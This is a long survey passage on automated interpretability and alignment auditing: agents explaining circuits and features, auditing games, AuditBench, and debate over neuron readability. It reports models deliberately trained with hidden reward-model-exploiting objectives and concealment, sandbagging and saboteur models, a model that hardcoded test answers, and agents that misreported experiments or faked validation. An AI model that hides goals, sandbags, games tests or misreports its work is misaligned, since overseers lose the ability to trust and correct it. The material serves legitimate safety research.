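| Correct tasks | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
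| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Quality of planned experiments (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role scores are easier to achieve than they look, because 72 of the 163 components had the role "mapper", so answering "mapper" every time would have scored 44 per cent. Descriptions are more informative but need a judge, and the two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also being tested. Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of favouritism by keeping the lower of the two judges' scores, which agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

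The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted the observations. Most of their problems came in testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half its attempts to run code failed, often because of basic programming errors such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that nearly always ran, but its experiments more often left part of the hypothesis untested. In one case, the circuit detected spam keywords, and the MLP only recognised each keyword. The agent thought that the MLP also gathered information from earlier tokens, but planned an experiment that didn't test this.

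### Getting the task right without looking inside

HyVE often reached the right answer without testing, though testing helped. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks HyVE got right fell from 83 to 69 per cent with Gemini, from 75 to 65 with Claude and from 63 to 60 with GPT-5.4.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched HyVE's accuracy of about 77 per cent on 31 tasks. It changed the model's activations to test its explanation in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it never loaded the model and worked out the task from the examples. An agent can guess a task such as "fraction of x so far" from a few inputs and outputs, so naming the task correctly is poor evidence that it has understood the circuit. HyVE did describe the components better than Claude Code.

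Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B. An earlier study had found ten components that the model uses to add three numbers. This circuit contains backup heads, as well as components that look important but have little effect. For example, the logit lens may show the correct sum at one of these components even though disabling it doesn't change the model's answer.

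Three people rated HyVE's descriptions of the components. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only one was correct and seven were wrong, mainly because Gemini assumed that a component mattered if the answer appeared there. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the artificial circuits, so success there may not carry over to real models. However, a single circuit is too little evidence to rank the three. Remembering the earlier study probably didn't help the models much, since it came out after their training data reportedly ended.

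Khan and colleagues concluded that such agents are most useful as assistants, and that people should be able to see failed experiments as well as successful ones.

### Finding the features as well as explaining them

Haklay's and Khan's agents start with a circuit that someone else found. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) instead combines a loop that finds features with a loop that explains them.

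A user might ask for features related to Spanish. The finding agent runs groups of prompts in Spanish and other languages through the model and records the activation of every feature. It then tests whether each feature activates more on the Spanish prompts, using a stricter test because it is checking thousands of features. A language model screens the candidates and rejects at least 96 per cent.

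The explaining agent takes a surviving feature and an initial description. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the description on seven measures, then revises it based on where it did worst. In one example, the original description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised one was about informal French in that setting. For another feature, descriptions about computer code and medical research both scored well, so the agent reported that the feature was polysemantic.

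Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the explaining agent with three models on features from Gemma 2 models. They compared each feature's one-pass description with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They concluded that revision consistently improves descriptions.

The figures don't support so firm a conclusion. If an original and its four revisions are equally good, a revision will rank first by chance 80 per cent of the time, or slightly less if the agent sometimes stopped early. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to 80 per cent, and the result for GPT-4o mini is below it. For one layer tested with Gemini, the original won 20.5 per cent of the time and each revision won between 17.5 and 24.5 per cent, roughly the 20 per cent expected by chance. The French example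 shows that revision can fix a bad description. To find out whether it usually does, researchers would need to compare each original with only its final revision, on new prompts.

The evidence for the finding agent is stronger. It found features for code, mathematics, harmful content and five groups of languages, and these features were more active on matching prompts than on random ones. It also recovered neurons that other researchers had found by hand in a model whose weights are mostly zero. But someone still has to choose the concept, as with a concept search, and supply labelled groups of prompts.

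One test combined the two stages. The researchers asked the system for a feature related to hazardous content, naming explosives, and then suppressed the feature it found in Gemma-2-2B. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request on that subject but still refused an unrelated illegal one. This is good evidence that the feature affects refusals, though it comes from very few prompts.

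*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a more recent agent that explains both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, revising the two explanations together. The agent also has to explain how they are connected. That could catch cases like the Llama neuron that promoted the name "John", where the published description covered only the inputs.

### Stronger models still misread their own results

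Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments. The closest thing to a repeat with stronger models is a different test, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026). Ten models each had to find the feature that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing. They searched 131,072 autoencoder features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B by writing texts and seeing which features those texts activated.

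The researchers compared each choice with a reference feature that people had selected. They measured how well the feature separated texts about the concept from other texts, and how far steering with it moved the model's output towards the concept. They also measured how prominent it was among all the features active on relevant texts. If *r* is the chosen feature's average rank by activation and *r*ₑ is the reference feature's, then

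prominence = 100 × 2*r*ₑ ÷ (*r* + *r*ₑ)

If a choice ranks 15th on average and the reference ranks 5th, the choice scores 100 × 10 ÷ 20, or 50. The overall score is the average of the three measures.

| Feature chosen by | Prominence | Separation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference) | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
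| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents could evidently find features that responded to the right texts, but those features had much less effect on what the model wrote.

Some of their experiments were very good. Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature for "cat" that activated at about 33 on sentences about real cats. It then tried "copycat killer", which activated the feature at 44, and "catalytic converter", which activated it at 25. It concluded that the feature was responding to the letters "cat" and chose a better one.

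Yet the same model made an elementary mistake when looking for a Portuguese feature. It wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that was more active on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2, searching for a feature about clinical symptoms, chose one that was strongly active on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this result as negligible in its report. Both models designed experiments that could expose their mistakes, but misread the results.

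The gap between agents and people may be smaller than the overall scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the reference feature. But its average rank was about 50 times lower than the reference's, so it scored only 4 for prominence. The steering comparison wasn't quite equal, because Tan and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to avoid garbled text but kept a preset strength for the reference features.

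Models with greater general ability tended to score higher overall, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the overall score and a widely used index of ability. Newer models will probably do better, though the example of Opus 5 suggests that even capable ones need checking.

### Steps that the tests leave out

Other software can find the circuits that Haklay's and Khan's agents started with. *MechRL* (2026), for instance, trains an agent to find circuits by removing connections from a network, and rewards it for keeping the circuit faithful to the model's behaviour. But an explainer connected to a circuit finder would add its own errors to the finder's. If the finder missed a backup head, the explainer would never examine that head, and might still produce a convincing account of the rest.

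Someone also has to decide which behaviours deserve a closer look. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a project that gave part of this choice to language models. GPT-5 mini annotated the 1,000 Wikipedia graphs, for about five cents per small graph, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting they were. The researchers then read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the prompt didn't mention water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently planned ahead. However, people wrote the criteria for an interesting graph, and nobody measured how many good examples were among the other 990.

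The networks in these tests are also small. The largest had about nine billion parameters, and many of the circuits came from GPT-2 or from artificial transformers with a few components. The amount of work may still be manageable for a larger model. At 14 tool calls per component, an agent would need about 770 calls to examine the 55 nodes in the pruned acronym graph described earlier. Checking its 55 explanations would be harder if nobody had studied the model before, because no program or published paper would contain the answers.

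Agents do much better when they can check their own progress. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude to improve sparse autoencoders on artificial data and left it running overnight. The score, which measures how well the autoencoder recovers features known to be in the data, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional human input over the next day, it reached 0.97, as good as a classifier trained on the correct answers. Claude could try an idea, see the score and keep whatever worked, but there is no such score for whether an explanation of a real network is true.

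In his November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argued that reviewing and trusting the agents' work had become harder than running experiments, which was no longer the bottleneck in this research. His group had seen agents claim to have switched off components when their code had not done so. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been working from.

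To check this kind of work, Tan's group built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, which tests whether the code followed the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold in new situations. Even human reviewers disagree about what counts as holding in a new situation. Tan added that the group didn't yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

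## How do people and agents compare on the same audit?

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who haven't been told the flaw try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one with four teams of people. Anthropic later had agents audit the same model, which is the closest thing so far to a direct contest between the two.

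### A model trained to exploit its grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used the model again in 2026, describe how it got its hidden objective. The objective concerns reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to write whatever gets high scores, so if a reward model mistakenly scores some kinds of answers too highly, the language model may learn to exploit that mistake.

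The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained in two stages. In the first, researchers trained it on invented documents about a fictional research paper, attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. If the model also acts on the other five, it has learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

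To win, an investigator who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe must still discover that the model does such things because it has learned that reward models give them higher scores.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The task was not trivial, since simple methods that used only prompts and answers failed to uncover the objective in an open copy of the model that Anthropic later built on Llama 3.3 70B. A feature from an autoencoder for the original Llama did give a clue, because it was related to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses reward models.

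### The agent's turn

Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its autoencoder features. The agent worked much as a person would. In one run, it used the interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

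A single run of the agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Three out of four sounds much better than 42 per cent, but four teams are very few. If each team had the same chance *p* of winning, the chance that at least three of them would win is

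4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

With *p* = 0.42 this comes to about 20 per cent, so people no better than the pooled agent could easily have got this result. With *p* = 0.13 it is below 1 per cent. The teams therefore almost certainly did better than a single run of the agent, but it is unclear whether they did better than many runs pooled together.

Unlike a human team, an agent can be copied and run many times at once. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes that share the post's title, says that a run takes three to eight hours and that the pooled agent started from ten reports. Ten runs would take 30 to 80 hours one after another, but in parallel they could finish within a working day.

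Pooling also seems to have wasted some of the agents' work. If ten runs each had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The pooled agent won only 42 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may come from runs making the same mistakes, since the same language model conducted all of them. The rest would come from cases in which the outer agent failed to recognise a right answer in one of the reports.

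### Why the scores aren't quite comparable

Anthropic developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, while the human teams had no chance to practice on it beforehand. The researchers took precautions against tuning the agent too closely to this case, but acknowledged that the results might not carry over to others.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Their skills also vary, and Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically useful sample. So researchers will probably never know the human success rate on this model much more precisely than "three out of four".

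Agents are convenient for comparing tools because they can repeat a game as often as researchers like. But a tool that fails to help an agent might still help a person, so agents are an imperfect substitute for people in these tests. The 2025 agent sometimes lost track of what it had already done over a long investigation, which is less of a problem for a person who takes notes.

A winning run can also contain mistakes. Anthropic published the final report from one, and it correctly traced the problem to invented research in the training data. But the report also claimed that the fabrication extended across "virtually all areas of human knowledge", when the planted documents were about a single imaginary paper. A reader who didn't know the answer would have to work out which of these claims was true.

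The same post describes another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for problems. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many worrying transcripts it produced, so automation on this scale can leave people with more to check.

### What the features contributed

According to the 2025 post, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The autoencoder had the unusual advantage of having learned its features from the same data as the target, including the documents about the imaginary paper, so the result is weaker support for browsing features than it seems. When the researchers gave the agent an autoencoder trained without those documents, the agent failed.

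Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the features had served as a roundabout way to search the training data. In their own version of the game, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and trained the autoencoder only on general text. The autoencoder didn't reliably help. The agent found features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

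Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, did better. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to write a recipe with chocolate in it, then read the descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions called the behaviour a known bias of reward models. The agent could win this way without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not seen earlier tools achieve reliably. However, the descriptions didn't help it find many more of the habits themselves.

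Earlier human research had made this easier than it would be with a new model, where an agent would have no such findings to guide its search. Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias in this model, just before its middle layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose to read the activations at that layer. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

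More information sometimes made the agent worse. It won more often when it could search only the text from the first stage of training than when it could search everything. With everything available, it apparently expected the flaw to come from the later stages, so it spent its time there and overlooked the invented documents. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports a similar problem with automated auditors more generally. Auditors given a codebase sometimes drew less bad behaviour out of the target, and giving them transcripts from the target had no convincing benefit.

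### Blind games with other models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) asked people to find models that deliberately underperform on tests. The study had ten models and only one team of investigators, so it could not estimate how often people succeed. It concluded in December 2025 that people were still the best at detection and that auditing agents had severe limitations. Sparse autoencoders looked promising, but only in work done after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. Agents have improved a lot in the year since.

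In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a person and an agent audit five models together. Three of the models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and the pair identified all three and cleared the other two. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the result doesn't separate the person's contribution from the agent's.

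### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B to get enough cases to compare tools properly. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The combinations gave 56 models.

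The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each target model in each of 13 set-ups. That made 11,648 in all, more than any group of people could have done.

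Three of the tools change how the target produces text. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone and in an assisted version, in which another model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results.

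| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Of the tools in this table, only steering needs access to the target's activations. The best results therefore came from methods that an outsider could in principle use on a model with hidden weights, if its developer allowed these kinds of prompts.

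On average, the five tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The same tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points on both groups with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens were of little use on any group.

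The success of even the winning tool, assisted text completion, depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. It succeeded 87 and 83 per cent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58 per cent and all four groups were the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the two groups trained on conversations. Completing raw text suits a model that learned its secret from raw text. Nobody knows which kind of training better resembles how a frontier model might acquire a real flaw.

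Autoencoder features did help in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In one of the models trained on documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features. These concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they prompted the agent to ask the right questions. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with assisted text completion.

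### The tool-to-agent gap

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did not improve the agent's results. They call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap and give three likely reasons for it.

Agents often failed to use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The assisted version reliably found some behaviours in models trained on documents, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway. The assisted tools worked better largely because the agent didn't have to think of good inputs and keep trying.

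Some tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri did help agents detect deference to users who are wrong, a behaviour that emerges over several turns. They found it in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they found a model's concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering towards honesty also distracted the agents, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents then investigated those faults.

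Agents also misread good evidence. One model had been trained to cheat on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For another model, Petri's summaries plainly described enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, which the agents mistook for sycophancy.

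People might make some of these mistakes too. AuditBench measured agents, so it can't show whether a person who saw the same output would have noticed the cheating. It also used one fairly weak investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect assistance to help less as agents improve.

### Tools designed for human eyes

On a Neuronpedia feature page, a person can skim highlighted passages and ignore what looks like noise. An agent receives the same material as one long text, and the noise takes up some of its attention. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of such tools too long and noisy for agents, so they added several stages of filtering. For the autoencoder, they took the 50 strongest features at each token and had a language model discard the tokens where these features had no common theme.

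Filtering makes the output easier to read, but it could also remove an odd feature that a curious person would click on. The autoencoder tool drew its features from 50 general prompts. A person following a hunch would write a new prompt, watch which features changed, and repeat. AuditBench didn't really test this loop, which is what makes interactive exploration useful.

Tools that answer in ordinary language seem a better fit for agents. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested this approach on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. Their oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read activations. It guessed wrong quite often, and because it was not trained to express doubt, its wrong answers could look much like its right ones. A fluent answer is easy for an agent to use but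 gives it little to check, whereas a feature page shows the passages its label is based on.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied how well such tools explain natural behaviour. They ran tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, through open models. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected answers, and an agent then edited the prompts to find what had caused them. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars.

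One user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function with two inputs, "max" and "min". The function multiplies max by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds the result down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

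Karvonen and colleagues turned experiments like this into a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if the change was 15 points or less. The false leads were plausible, since the investigating agent had chosen to test them.

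In some versions of the test, Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions on either model studied, and they didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings, but it found no improvement. A weak investigator therefore probably doesn't explain why the tools failed to help. Barez and colleagues cite this study in concluding that current tools of this kind give agents no clear gains.

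The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Opus had to infer the link from hints, which were misleading about as often as they were helpful.

This may be why the same kinds of tool do well in auditing games. A planted secret tends to show up as something out of place. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an investigator can look for concepts that are active at the start of its answer but appear nowhere in the conversation. In the Gemma example, by contrast, "max" and "min" were in the prompt, so a list of active concepts would include them whether or not they had caused the error. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model,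 so their planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that emerge during ordinary training.

Supporters of these tools often say they are best for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples from work on natural language autoencoders. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. In all four, Opus could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This makes the examples weaker evidence for the tools, although a tool could still save time by showing which of several reasonable guesses to test first.

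The study is also limited to behaviours whose causes someone could find by editing the prompt. Researchers need interpretability most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for these harder ones, but the study didn't test them directly.

Karvonen and colleagues also had to stop the predictors from changing the prompt or the model's activations, because either would have nearly revealed the answer. This ruled out patching and steering, which a person using PatchLens or Neuronpedia would normally use to test for a cause. The result is strong evidence against relying on activations alone to explain natural behaviour. An agent that could also patch and steer might do better, but it would have to beat one that only edited the prompt. Editing the prompt takes much less work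 and was enough to explain Gemma's mistake.

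## What have people noticed that automated pipelines missed, and what have people misread?

When someone reports something surprising about an ordinary network, it can take years to find out whether they were right. Nobody knows the answer in advance, unlike in an auditing game, where the researchers who trained the model do. Most of the evidence about what people notice and misread therefore comes from individual cases, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking discovery than a failed hunch. Controlled experiments are rarer, and in the most useful one, people looked at charts of artificial data.

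### The neuron for cats and cars

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They and four colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), which became one of the founding articles of mechanistic interpretability. They considered whether the neuron was detecting some feature that cats and cars share, but rejected the idea because feature visualisation had produced pictures containing eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car bodies. The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity.

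The article's other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread, in the next layer, into a set of neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across these neurons to save space, and that later layers could recover it from the combination. They used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata now says it was the only circuit of this kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

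In October 2026, after many months of studying neurons and circuits, Cammarata withdrew both readings. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of his essay on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron. Round things, such as balls and wheels, have the opposite effect.

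The old pictures were misleading because a program that searches for the highest possible activation can add irrelevant details. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures whether or not the neuron needed them. Cammarata's group changed the settings so that the search would activate the network more as real photographs do. They also looked at what suppressed the neuron, which the earlier work had largely ignored.

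According to Leiphone, the "dog neurons" respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking into the lens. Later neurons use this information to recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata found nothing that uses the combination to recover a hidden car, although the storage explanation requires such a mechanism.

If Cammarata is right, experts misread two of the best-known examples in their field, and the mistake went uncorrected for about six years. This wouldn't refute superposition in general, since small networks pack features together when researchers train them on suitable artificial data. But he says these examples had convinced much of the field, himself included, that neurons were the wrong thing to study.

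The correction required better pictures as well as closer looking, and Leiphone reports that agents helped to trace and cut connections in the car-and-dog circuit. The new readings could also be wrong, since they come from one of the people who made the old ones. A direct test of the V-shape reading would use images of V shapes without cats or cars, and images of cats and cars from angles that show no V.

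### How a neuron might come to do several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to respond to something related as well, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well conclude that it detects a spelling pattern and an unrelated phrase about home repairs.

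If a neuron grew by small steps, the other things it responds to should be close to the one an analyst already knows, and the analyst can look for them there. Knowing that one response would be almost no help in finding the others if the network packed features together arbitrarily.

A determined person can find a chain of small steps between almost any two things. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. If every concept has 20 close neighbours, three steps could lead to as many as 20³ = 8,000 concepts, and four steps to as many as 160,000. An analyst who accepts chains of four steps could therefore explain nearly any mixture of concepts, including one that the network packed into a neuron at random.

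Watching a neuron during training is a better test, because it shows the order of the steps. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the explanation would have failed for that neuron. Cammarata suggested the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop. He says it has since held up everywhere he has looked, but he was looking for it. A blind test could mix real neurons with fakes, each made by combining the responses of two unrelated neurons, and ask raters to find a chain in every one. If the raters found chains in the fakes just as often, their explanations of the real neurons would be worth little.

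Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons. According to Leiphone, he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This version has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the layer. The 10 neurons stayed readable and became broader, and one replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. If the network had packed features arbitrarily, each neuron should have responded to a jumble of unrelated features.

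This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer. But the layer detects simple shapes, and curves and circles are similar enough that even a random mixture of them might look sensible. A language model would be a harder test, because its neurons could mix things as different as Korean text and web server requests.

The image results did hold over a wide range of sizes. Cammarata modernised InceptionV1's design without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, while he and his colleagues had found almost none in the original. He then trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range in size and considered all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

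### The 90 per cent estimate and the Titanic neuron

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In the project he started at OpenAI, which led to the 2023 paper on GPT-2 XL, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two projects used different models and standards, so the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent doesn't measure progress.

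A pole is either a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones, so a neuron can have a different job at each pole and still count as clean. If the two poles were independent, 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two different jobs.

The figure also depends on how many of the weak activations a reader considers. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Readers have to judge whether that is one job or several. Considering only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, based on fairly small samples. He doesn't attach much importance to a single score, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

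The Titanic neuron is also the clearest published case of people catching something a tool missed. The tool had found that the neuron did several unrelated jobs. People who looked at these cases saw that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used only the text before each activation, so it couldn't detect this pattern. In an invented sentence such as "For her birthday she got a toy boat", the neuron might become active at "toy", even though nothing up to that point has to do with ships.

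A fixed procedure can make this kind of mistake on every neuron it examines. The automated description of the Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" had a similar gap because it covered only the neuron's inputs. Once someone notices such a gap, engineers can change the procedure and rerun it on the whole network.

Cammarata says that when his group studies these "unrelated jobs" in depth, they almost always turn out to be something of this kind, but he doesn't give a count. Investigating only the untidy neurons also risks bias, because extra study can then make neurons look cleaner but never messier. A fair audit would look just as closely at neurons that seemed clean at first, since some may have a rare second job, like the Colorado neuron that also responded to tornadoes. Even Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's co-authors on the companion paper, accept that some neurons are genuinely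 polysemantic.

### What other researchers made of the essay

Leiphone reports that an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" called the essay an important moment in the history of science. Researchers elsewhere were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America article that summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts had worked on the 2023 tests in which OpenAI's best neuron descriptions often failed.

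Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the meaning of "readable" too far.

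Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent refer to different things. Cammarata estimates what share of a model's parts a person can describe. Hilton is talking about how much of the model's working anyone understands, including how the parts combine, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Knowing that a neuron is about the Titanic doesn't explain how a model writes an essay about shipwrecks. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

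Some of those combinations would be very large. A group posting as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). The group looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the increase in loss within 2.9 per cent, the rise seen in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

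Qwen3-14B needed about 187,000 neurons per token. If 2 to 4 per cent of those were of a kind Cammarata's group doesn't yet understand, each token would involve between 3,700 and 7,500 unexplained neurons. Even if the rest all had good labels, an analyst would still have to work out what about 180,000 neurons were doing together.

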